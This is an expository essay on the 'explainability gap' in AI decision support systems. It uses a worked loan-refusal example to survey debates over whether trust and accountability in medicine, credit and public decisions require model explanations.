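# The explainability gap in AI decision support

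## What the explainability gap is

Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and courts use predictive models to help them make decisions about people. A model takes in facts about a case and produces a score, a category or a recommendation, often with no indication of how it reached that result. The explainability gap is the difference between the explanation someone needs for a task or duty, such as checking the output or justifying a refusal, and the explanation available to them. The size of the gap depends on the person as well as the model. For the same model, it can be very different for a data scientist who can read the code and an applicant who has a two-line letter.

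The systems concerned are decision support systems, whose output informs a decision for which a person or organisation remains accountable. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) distinguishes systems that support human decisions from systems that decide automatically. Its own example is automatic software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. There are billions of placements a day, with a couple of dozen milliseconds for each, and nobody reviews them individually. In medicine, systems mostly support human decisions. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) adopts a description in which such systems supply knowledge and recommendations, while clinicians, patients and health care organisations make the decision. In practice, a decision support system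 can be close to fully automatic if the clerk who is formally the decision-maker approves every recommendation within seconds.

### A loan refusal

Take a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 0.30. Its model uses two facts, the applicant's debt and time in the current job, and gives these risks:

| | Long time in the job | Short time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| **Low debt** | 0.10 | 0.15 |
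| **High debt** | 0.20 | 0.40 |

An applicant has high debt and a short time in the job. The model puts the risk at 0.40, and the lender refuses.

Neither fact alone would have led to a refusal. High debt by itself adds 0.10 to the lowest risk, and a short time in the job adds 0.05. If the two effects only added up, the applicant's risk would be 0.25 and the loan would be approved. The remaining 0.15 comes from having both at once. Real credit models have more inputs, but an explanation can go wrong with only two.

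### Where the opacity comes from

A model is a black box when the people concerned cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or state withholds how the model works, perhaps to protect a trade secret. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or statistics. The third is the model's complexity, which can prevent even people with access and technical skill from understanding it.

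The remedy depends on which of these is at work. The lender's model is simple, and it is a black box to the applicant only because the lender keeps the table private, so publishing the table would solve the problem immediately. A developer could meet a demand for disclosure by publishing a neural network's millions of parameters, but this would explain almost nothing. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a study of cardiovascular professionals, describes many of the most sophisticated models in healthcare as inscrutable even to technical experts.

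In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for a technical property of the model, whether anyone can trace how it gets from inputs to outputs, and "interpretability" for whether a particular person can make sense of it. A highly explainable model can still be impossible to interpret for a doctor or claimant who lacks the skill to understand it.

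Pierce and colleagues identify unclear terms as a source of opacity, one that is not among Burrell's three. They cite a review of algorithms that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The review found 44 different definitions of the condition in use. A doctor could follow every step of such a model and still not know which definition its warning was based on. The lender has the same problem on a smaller scale, because "default" might mean one missed payment or a loan written off. A risk of 0.40 means little until someone specifies which.

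### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow its calculation directly. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) calls this "simulatability", a term from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, meaning that a person can think through each step from the data to the decision. The lender's table easily meets this standard. Decision trees and linear regressions are the usual examples, but a simple form does not help much once the model is big. Martens and Provost worked with text classifiers that had one variable per word, tens of thousands to millions in all, and a person learns little from reading a million coefficients, even when the calculation is a simple sum.

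A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction. One well-known method, LIME, builds a simpler surrogate model that approximates the black box near a single prediction, so the explanation describes the surrogate. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) makes a basic distinction between explanations that come from the model itself and those that come from a surrogate.

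Feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. For the refused applicant, it divides a rise in risk of 0.30, from the lowest risk of 0.10 to 0.40. Half of that rise comes from the two inputs in combination, not from either alone, and attribution methods use different rules to split that half.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the output. For the loan applicant, the risk would have been 0.15 with low debt or 0.20 with a longer time in the job, and the loan would have been approved in either case. Martens and Provost gave an early and exact version of the idea for documents. Their explanation is a set of words. Removing them all changes the document's classification, but removing only some of them does not. In one example, a web page was no longer classified as adult content after six words, including "welcome", were removed. Martens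 and Provost found "welcome" odd until they noticed that adult sites often open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age.

Under that definition, "high debt" is by itself a complete explanation of the loan decision, and so is "short time in the job." The lender could truthfully give either one, and an applicant told only about the debt would never learn that job tenure had also counted.

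All of this concerns explaining a single output, which the literature calls a local explanation. A global explanation covers how the model behaves across all cases, which here means the full table and the 0.30 threshold. Martens and Provost argue that the kind of explanation needed depends on its use. A customer who questions a decision needs the reasons for that decision, while a person who works with decision support needs reasons for every case that actually comes up. Credit scoring was often stricter, they observe, because every decision the system could make had to be justifiable, sometimes before the lender switched it on. Lenders therefore used linear models with a few intuitive variables even where nonlinear ones predicted better.

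### Who asks, and for what

Preece, Harborne and colleagues argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) that people cannot agree on what "explainable" means because several communities want explanations of a system for different purposes.

The developer wants to debug the model, which means finding out why the risk jumps to 0.40. Suppose the training data held only thirty borrowers with both high debt and a short time in the job, and twelve of them defaulted. That gives 0.40, but with so few cases, the true rate could well be below the threshold. The developer needs the whole table and the records behind it to find this out.

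The user here is the loan officer, who has to decide whether to rely on the figure for this applicant. The officer may know that the applicant is a nurse who has just moved between hospitals, so a short time in the job is weak evidence of risk. The officer can use that knowledge only if they can see that tenure entered the calculation and that the risk would have been 0.20 without it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

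The applicant wants to challenge the decision, or at least to know what to do next. They may ask whether the employment record is correct, or whether paying off some of the debt would be enough. They may also object to the rule itself, arguing that changing jobs should not count against anyone. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman contrasts the dashboards a developer might use to probe a credit model with what the person scored may want, which can be as little as learning that a late payment lowered their score. That is probably enough for someone who plans to reapply, but it provides little basis for an appeal.

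An auditor has to check the system as a whole. This includes finding out whether a short time in the job goes along with being young or with having taken years out to raise children, how often people in the 0.40 cell really default, and who chose the figure of 0.30. No explanation of a single refusal, however good, provides this information. Some of what an auditor needs to know is not about outputs. For example, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* notes that safety certifiers need to know what steps the builders took to verify and validate the system. It also reports interviews in which stakeholders wanted global and local explanations together, sometimes with the global explanation pointing to particular cases.

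Other lists run longer. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, for instance, include the managers who decide whether to adopt a system in the first place.

### Other gaps with similar names

Writers use "explainability gap" to mean different things. Shacklett (2020), in *Why is machine learning so hard to explain?*, uses it for the difficulty of getting business colleagues to back a technology they do not understand. Dataiku, a software vendor, uses the plural for missing traceability that delays a product launch. The non-profit Partnership on AI describes a gap between explainability in practice, which mostly serves engineers, and the goal of transparency for people outside the organisation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) uses the term for the distance between those who build explanation tools and those meant to use them.

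The meaning of "explainability" also varies. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) notes that ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists use the word for different but related concepts. In a footnote added after publication, *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* acknowledges that the definition of explainability it had quoted was originally a definition of interpretability.

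An older line of work has a more exact "gap model". In *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (2006), Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues asked why marketing managers had such a low opinion of systems that demonstrably improved decisions. They cite a report that only 5 to 6% of retailers used models to optimise prices. They compared the manager's mental model of the market, the system's model, and the true model that generates events in the world, with a gap between each pair. They proposed bringing the manager's mental model closer to the system's, an idea they developed in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations* (2009). In their 2006 experiment, managers' mental models shifted significantly when the system told them both how much better they could do and what to correct. Either kind of feedback alone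 had little effect.

In this framework, Kayande and colleagues explicitly assume that the system is good and better than the manager. Martens and Provost relax this assumption. They argue that even when a model outperforms its users overall, there are often many cases where the user is right and the model is wrong, so an explanation should be able to lead to changes in the model too. They also split the single "user" into developers, managers and customers, which brings the number of gaps to seven.

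The assumption matters a good deal for decisions about people. If the 0.40 is wrong for the nurse, an explanation that persuades the loan officer to accept it narrows the gap between officer and system but causes overreliance, which means following wrong advice.

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) starts from a still broader idea, the "sociotechnical gap" between what people need from a system socially and what the technology can support. The computer scientist Mark Ackerman described this gap in 2000. Because social needs shift while technical systems stay rigid, Ehsan and colleagues doubt that anyone can close it permanently, and they propose mapping it instead. This is a reasonable warning against treating the explainability gap as a single quantity that a better algorithm will reduce to zero.

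### Three distances

Much of the confusion eases if one splits the gap into three distances, which researchers measure by different means.

**From the model to the explanation.** Here the issue is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Someone might explain the lender's model by saying that high debt adds 0.10 and a short time in the job adds 0.05. This explanation is clear, and it is correct for three of the four kinds of applicant. For the fourth, the one who was turned down, it gives 0.25 and an approval. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", according to which any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. This result does not specify which inputs those are or whether they matter to anyone.

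An explanation can be faithful to the model without improving a loan officer's decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes one way this happens. Many explanations show which parts of the input a model used but not why, and people tend to fill in the reason by assuming the model relied on whatever they would have thought important. An officer who already worries about debt sees "high debt" on the screen, accepts it, and never asks about the applicant's job. To detect this problem, researchers need to run an experiment with people, not just test the algorithm, and they need to know which pieces of advice were wrong.

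**From what an organisation owes to what it can produce.** The provider that builds a system and the deployer that uses it to make decisions are often different organisations. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. They think EU law is getting better at settling who has that duty, but that reconstructing how the decision was made remains harder. Suppose the lender bought its model and receives only the number 0.40. It owes the applicant a reason but cannot write even the simple letter about debt. The provider may hold the full table, but if it has retrained the model since the refusal, its current table describes a different model from the one used for the decision.

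## The argument that trust needs explanation

A loan officer who sees only the figure 0.40 has to decide whether to go along with it. The best-known argument for explanation starts from this position and has four steps:

1. An organisation should use a decision support system only if its users can tell when to rely on it.
2. To tell this, users need access to the grounds of its output, meaning the facts the model used and how it combined them.
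3. A black-box model gives them no such access.
4. An explanation does.

If this argument is right, nobody should use a black-box model to advise on decisions about people unless it comes with an explanation. Most of the debate concerns medicine, where errors can kill and where doctors have often used treatments successfully without knowing why they work.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel of experts defined it as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health care task, which leaves the person who trusts it open to betrayal. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Trust is warranted when the person has good grounds for it, and the panel agreed that health care should promote only warranted trust. A loan officer who trusts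 the lender's model because the screen looks professional has unwarranted trust, even if the model is excellent.

People often defend explanation as a way to raise trust. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* reports some consensus in the literature that black boxes can make clinicians and patients lose trust in AI systems, on the reasoning that people trust what they can understand. That may be true, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) notes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. More trust is good only if the system deserves it. The four-step argument is about warranted trust, so a survey in which doctors feel more confident with explanations is not evidence for it.

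Users can also fail to trust a system that deserves it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these arrests. In a retrospective study, the tool alone recognised more of them and did so faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the tool did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without it. They rarely acted adequately on its alerts, even though they knew how well it had performed.

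Dispatchers may have ignored the tool because it did not indicate which part of a call had triggered an alert. False alarms are another possible cause. Fewer than 1% of the calls involve a cardiac arrest, and when an event is that rare, even a good tool can give more false alerts than correct ones. For example, if a hypothetical tool received 10,000 calls, 100 of them involving arrests, and flagged 80 of the arrests and 3% of the other calls, it would give 80 correct alerts and 297 false ones. A dispatcher could know that this tool outperforms human colleagues and still be right to doubt any particular alert.

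"When to rely on it" could therefore mean for which tasks and patients, or in which individual cases. An overall record of performance can be used to answer the first question but is much less help with the second, so the argument for explanation is stronger there.

### The case for explanation

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, call explainability "a necessary requirement" for meeting the challenges that AI poses in clinical decision support. They note that even a clinically validated system makes mistakes. Some are random, caused by noise or recording errors, and others are systematic, for instance because the training data did not represent a certain kind of patient. When the doctor and the system disagree, the system's overall accuracy does not settle which of them is wrong. If doctors can see which factors drove the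 recommendation, they can at least check whether those factors make clinical sense. Without that information, they may end up following the system to avoid blame.

Amann and colleagues compare decision support systems with laboratory tests. Doctors understand the general biochemistry behind a blood test but cannot explain an individual result. By analogy, a decision support system could come with a general ranking of its most important inputs, or with an explanation of each prediction. Amann and colleagues think the general ranking might be enough for some uses, while others will regularly need explanations of each prediction to protect patients.

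Their position is less absolute than the word "necessary" suggests. They expect explanations to resolve disagreements mostly where the error is systematic, since random errors are much harder to spot. They also accept performance alone where no explanation is possible. Two years later, in the paper on the Copenhagen tool, Amann and colleagues concluded that each system needs its own assessment that considers who uses it, in what setting and with what role in the decision.

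The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build interpretable models instead. She accepts that users need to know why a model produced an output, but denies that a post hoc explanation tells them. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model completely would itself be the model, so nobody would need the black box, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere.

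*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, traces the problem to the history of the field. Machine learning developed through low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single error does little harm. People then applied the same habits to high-stakes decisions, and most never tried to build an interpretable model. Rudin and Carlson doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

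That depends on how accurate interpretable models can be on each task, which is disputed. Rudin's argument against explanations applies to surrogate models but not to all explanations, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "With a longer time in the job, the risk would have been 0.20" is exactly true of the lender's model without being a copy of it.

### Do users have to be able to tell?

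A user who sometimes overrules a system can do worse than one who always follows it. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in 12 of them. The system was wrong in five of those cases and right in seven. Even if the doctor's alternative is correct in all five, the final decisions are right in 88 cases, two fewer than if the doctor had always followed the system. Pierce and colleagues hold that a physician is justified in using a system that is more accurate than any other tool available, even if the framework behind its recommendations later turns out to be wrong.

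Someone still has to establish that an AI system is accurate, but it need not be the user. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out that many physicians know little about the trials that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug. They prescribe it because they know the FDA and other experts have examined it. Babic and colleagues think medical AI could work in a similar way.

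This is a good answer when the model has all the relevant information the user has. But the loan officer also knows why the nurse has been in the job for such a short time. The officer cannot learn from a regulator's approval, however well founded, whether the model used job tenure.

### Reliability without reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard that critics of black boxes want to impose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. London's explanation, which Pierce and colleagues quote, is that medicine's knowledge of underlying causes "is in its infancy", so doctors often have treatments that work before they understand why. He thinks careful testing is a better guide than theory when causal knowledge is patchy, and he would limit each AI system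 to tasks on which testing has shown it to be accurate.

Reasons can also mislead. Pierce and colleagues give the example of dopamine, which doctors gave to patients to prevent acute kidney injury. The physiological explanation was sensible, since dopamine increases urine output, but randomised trials linked the drug to more kidney injury and more deaths, and doctors abandoned the practice.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this attitude into a theory of justified belief, which they call computational reliabilism. Someone is justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may trust a given dose because the system is reliable, even though they cannot follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence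 can establish reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the way someone built the model;
- the history of successful and failed implementations;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán took this list from earlier work on computer simulations, and he and Jongsma say it needs adjusting for medical AI. Under their formal definition, a system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy if the system is reliable than if it is unreliable and produced its earlier good results by luck. This definition is comparative and sets no minimum level of reliability. How reliable a dosing system has to be depends on what a wrong dose does to the patient, and has to be worked out separately from the theory.

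Durán and Jongsma also argue against explanation as a source of trust. They say an algorithm that explains a black box is no less opaque to users, so the same problem arises for the explanation. This is persuasive for a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. It is weaker for a counterfactual explanation, because the loan officer can change the job tenure, run the model again and see whether 0.20 comes out. At one point Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it. *Transparent AI* (2021), a commentary on their article, also interprets them as treating transparency as necessary.

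A justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first and accept the prediction, so more evidence about the algorithm would not settle their disagreement.

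Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reject the comparison with drugs in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They argue that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many black-box algorithms change as they receive new information. They add that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on people. The first objection is weaker for medical devices in the European Union, where regulators currently authorise fixed models and review updates to them. The second is harder to answer, because developers can often choose a more intelligible model, an option nobody had with aspirin.

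Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, grants that a black box may be reliable but objects that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give worse care. He would allow black boxes for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose accuracy the doctor can confirm independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. The co-pilot exception weakens the claim that users need to know the grounds for an output, because sometimes they can check the output itself. Under their protocol, the Copenhagen dispatchers check an alert by asking the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The loan officer has no such check, because nobody will know for months or years whether the applicant would have defaulted.

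### When a good record misleads

A model's record of accuracy comes from particular patients in a particular place. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that was very good at picking out high-risk patients from X-rays, but its performance dropped sharply elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive care patients, which did not help it predict risk at other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Patil, Jha and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluations of sepsis prediction tools already in use, including the Epic Sepsis Model, have also shown performance declining from one setting to another.

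Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions, and a reliabilist can say that each hospital should run its own tests. That is reasonable, but testing takes time and outcome data, and the population can change again in the meantime. Amann and colleagues argue that explanation methods let developers catch such errors before clinical validation begins. The Mount Sinai case does not prove this, since use outside the hospital exposed the failure. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also cites research in which explanations could fail to reveal that a model relied on a spurious correlation.

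Rare cases are a separate difficulty. Pierce and colleagues observe that accuracy justifies using a system across a whole group of patients but does not show where it goes wrong for an individual. If the lender tested its model on 10,000 applicants and only 100 had both high debt and a short time in the job, the model could be wrong about all 100 and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. The figure of 0.40 is based on thirty borrowers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.58. An explanation that lists debt and job tenure does not show this uncertainty either. To judge it, the officer needs to know how many similar borrowers were in the data.

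Some models are right for the wrong reasons. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have sent asthmatic patients home without the extra care that had kept more of them alive.

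More testing on the same kind of records would not have caught this problem, because those records contain the same pattern. London replies that the model was accurate about who dies under standard practice, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose. He is right, but someone has to notice that the purpose is different. A prospective trial of the model as a guide to admissions could also reveal the problem, but only by harming asthmatic patients in the trial. This argument is probably the best reply to reliabilism. It supports having an expert examine what the model has learned before anyone uses it, but it does not show that every doctor needs an explanation with every prediction.

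### How much a user can learn from outside

A black box hides its calculation, but users can still learn how it behaves by testing it, so the claim that it gives no access to its grounds is too strong. A loan officer who is allowed to enter made-up applicants can recover the lender's whole table in four tries. A model with fifty two-valued inputs has more than a quadrillion possible combinations, so testing won't reveal it completely, but the officer can still use it to answer a question about the case at hand.

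Babic and colleagues recommend letting users vary a model's inputs or add data. They compare this to a decision aid that a neonatologist and prospective parents can use together when a baby may be born at the edge of viability, to see how uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. They think a model's stable behaviour when users test it this way matters more for trust than an explanation does.

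Human experts are opaque too. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* describes the brain as a black box and notes how easily people rationalise their decisions afterwards. But a patient or colleague can question a doctor about the parts of a decision that matter to them. Users can do this to a limited extent with a system that lets them vary the inputs, but not with one that just returns a single number.

### Explanations that create unearned confidence

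The remaining step, that an explanation gives users the grounds they lack, has drawn the most criticism. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that people expect of them, at least for decisions about individual patients. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warned that advice that seems transparent can cause overconfidence. She thinks explanations can be useful for auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases, which is a job for specialists with time to investigate.

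Babic and colleagues attribute the confidence to "ersatz understanding", users' false impression that they understand the model better. Developers typically fit a surrogate to the black box's predictions, not to the original patient data, so the reasons drawn from it may have played no part in the prediction. People also tend to fit explanations into a story that matches what they already believe. The explanations can be unstable, too. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why.

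This could happen even to the loan officer. If an explanation only added up the separate effects of debt and job tenure, the officer would feel able to judge the model's outputs but would be wrong about the one applicant whose refusal needs a second look.

Hatherley and colleagues think the critics ask too much. Doctors' explanations of their own judgements often do not match the process that produced those judgements, but their colleagues rely on the explanations anyway. Scientists make good use of models and idealisations that are literally false. A rough explanation can help a doctor predict how an AI system's output would change with different inputs, and some experiments have found that such explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also object that human explanations can be biased and cause overconfidence too.

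The last objection is a weak defence. If human explanations mislead, that is a reason to be cautious about both human and AI explanations. The useful comparison is between the same doctor's decisions with and without the AI's explanation, and neither side can settle that by argument.

Rudin agrees with Babic and colleagues that post hoc explanations are poor evidence of how a model works, but they give opposite advice. Rudin would give up black-box models, while Babic and colleagues would mostly keep them and drop the demand for explanation, because they expect black boxes to be more accurate on images and genetic data. For higher-risk devices, they want well-designed clinical trials that test how a system performs when its intended users operate it. They make an exception for systems that help allocate scarce resources, such as dialysis machines, where they would require an interpretable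 model, even a less accurate one, to make the procedure fair.

### The transplant society's position

In the European Society for Organ Transplantation's April 2026 position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) headed one section "Trust in AI Systems Should Be Based on Performance, Not Promise". They ask for strong results on the intended task, including for patient groups that training data often underrepresent. They also want developers to look for gaps and report where predictions are less reliable. In the longer run, they expect the most convincing basis for trust to be evidence from real use that the systems have improved outcomes or decisions.

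They say that feature attribution has shown promise in models of transplant outcomes. But they warn of an "explainability paradox", in which an explanation makes clinicians more confident in a system that is wrong and so worsens their decisions. They conclude that explanations themselves need evaluation and cannot replace validation. They ask transplant professionals to understand, in a way suited to each role, what a system is for, which data and patients its developers used, and where it is weak.

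The paper came out of discussions in a working group that included clinicians, patients, data scientists and ethicists. The group revised the statements until it agreed on them, without a formal vote, and a survey of the society's members gave broadly consistent answers. The paper is good evidence of what one profession is prepared to endorse, but it relies on studies by others for the claim that explanations mislead clinicians, so it adds no new evidence for that claim.

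The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had earlier taken a similar view. According to Amann and colleagues (2022), the group considered explainability useful but not necessary for trustworthy AI, as long as systems without it offer other kinds of transparency, such as detailed documentation of data and algorithms and openness about limitations.

Organ allocation poses a problem for the transplant society's position because donated organs are scarce, like the dialysis machines in Babic and colleagues' example. A patient who doesn't receive an organ may reasonably want assurance that the decision was fair, as well as proof that the system predicts well. A good predictive record cannot provide that assurance on its own.

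### What would test the steps

The claim that users should be able to tell when to rely on a system is partly a value judgement. The factual part is whether users make better decisions by using their own judgement than by always following the system's advice. To test this, researchers must check users' decisions against the correct answer in each case, and compare the number of system errors users corrected with the number of correct outputs they overruled.

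To test whether users need to know the grounds for an output, researchers could give one group a performance record broken down by type of patient and another group an interpretable model, so that the explanation's accuracy is not in doubt. Some cases should come from a hospital where the model does badly. If the group with the record spots bad advice as often as the group with the interpretable model, its members did not need to know the grounds.

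How much access users have to a black box depends mainly on the form of the model and on whether the provider's contract allows them to run it on altered inputs.

The claim that explanations supply the grounds for trust needs two kinds of test. The first compares the explanation with what the model computed, and requires no human users. The second compares people who see advice with an explanation to people who see only the advice, and measures how often each group follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. A third group should get an uninformative explanation, to separate the effect of learning something from the effect of being reassured. Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for these tests. In one study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, people reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were uninformative or genuine.

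## The argument that accountability needs explanation

Many writers think an organisation cannot meet a demand for accountability without explaining how its model works. A loan applicant makes such a demand by asking what entitles the lender to turn them down. A good record of predictions may be reason enough for the lender to rely on its model, but it does not answer the applicant's question.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) defines accountability as a relation between two parties in which one must justify its conduct to the other and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. In his example, a bank's automated system refuses a loan and the customer demands a justification. The bank describes how the system works and why it suits the purpose. If the customer rejects this account, the bank might have to give the case to a person for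 a new decision, or face a penalty.

A lender that explains a refusal to the applicant fully and honestly is still not accountable if nobody can act when the explanation reveals a bad decision. An explanation also differs from a justification. "High debt and a short time in the job put your risk at 0.40" explains the refusal. To justify it, the lender has to show that it is right to refuse people on those grounds. The case for explanation depends on whether the lender can do this without knowing how the model reached its figure.

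### Who answers to whom

A single decision can involve four relations of accountability, and they call for different explanations.

The lender is accountable to the applicant, the person affected by the decision. The applicant needs to know the facts and the rule behind the refusal, in terms that someone without training can follow, and why the lender thinks the rule is fair. The applicant also needs somewhere to take a complaint.

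Professionals are accountable to their patients or clients. A doctor who recommends an operation after seeing a high risk score has to give reasons of their own, which a medical board or court may later judge. To do this, the doctor needs to know what outcome the score predicts, how often it is wrong for similar patients, and which facts it leaves out, but does not need the model's equations. A loan officer is in a similar position, but works for the lender rather than the applicant.

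An organisation answers to a court or regulator, which can demand documents and hire experts. Technical difficulty therefore matters less here than whether the evidence still exists. A regulator may want the version of the model running on the day of the refusal, the data that went into it, error rates for different groups, and the minutes of the meeting that set the threshold at 0.30.

The provider answers to the deployer, mostly through a contract. A lender that buys its model needs test results, a list of known weaknesses, notice of any retraining, and permission to run the model on altered inputs. If the provider breaches the contract, the lender can claim damages or stop paying. A lender that did not secure these terms in the contract will have little to offer the applicant or the regulator later.

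### Reasons that everyone could accept

Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, observe that research on explainable AI has paid much less attention to why algorithms should be explainable than to what explanations are. Binns offers one answer. He starts from the problem that a loan applicant may not share a bank's standards, even after the bank has explained its decision. The bank might say that its model predicted well for past borrowers, and the applicant might reply that a correlation is no basis for judging an individual. Always deferring to the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while always deferring to the applicant's would let anyone with unusual standards veto even a careful system.

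Binns's solution comes from political philosophy. According to the idea of public reason, associated with John Rawls, rules that bind everyone need a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or wider moral outlook. Applied to algorithms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Those who hold power over others must justify their use of it in terms that all reasonable people could accept.
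2. An organisation that uses an algorithm to make decisions about people exercises such power.
3. Every such system contains disputable assumptions about what counts as knowledge and what is fair.
4. The organisation must therefore state those assumptions and defend them on shared grounds.

The lender would have to say where its data came from, how often the model errs in each direction, why 0.30 is a reasonable threshold, and what it has done to prevent discrimination. Little of this concerns how the model computed 0.40, and Binns says that a system's goals can matter more than how it works. But he thinks that if an organisation can say only that a neural network produced the result, its justification may fail automatically.

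The first premise is more controversial for private firms than for governments, and Binns accepts that governments may have to meet stricter standards. He also does not specify what the shared principles are. They would probably forbid a lender from refusing people because of their religion, but they are unlikely to determine whether the threshold should be 0.30 or 0.35.

Sometimes the justification depends on how the model works. Binns discusses insurers who charged women less because women, on average, drive more responsibly. Being a woman does not itself cause careful driving, and some people think only a cause can justify treating individuals differently. The same objection could apply to a lender's use of job tenure, and a lender that does not know whether its model uses tenure cannot answer it.

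### Speaking up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues more directly that individuals have a right to explanation. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden.

The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. People use it to influence what the rules are, to plan so that they meet them, and to get mistakes corrected. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, either because these have coercive power or because they distribute things that people need. Her argument has four premises:

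1. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if the people subject to them can engage in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this ability.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

One objection to the third premise is that people need only evidence that something has gone wrong. Vredenburgh replies that they often would not recognise that evidence. A job applicant who learns that they were rejected because of a poor credit score may not know that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. They need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

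She wants an explanation that states the rule in general terms, gives the main reasons for it, and adds causal information about what helps people satisfy it, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. This differs from what most explanation software produces, and it does not have to trace how the model reached a particular output. She also expects people to need help, and would give them free experts and advocates, much as caseworkers explain welfare decisions to claimants. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites Grote and Paulo as doubting that laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly, and this help would partly answer that doubt.

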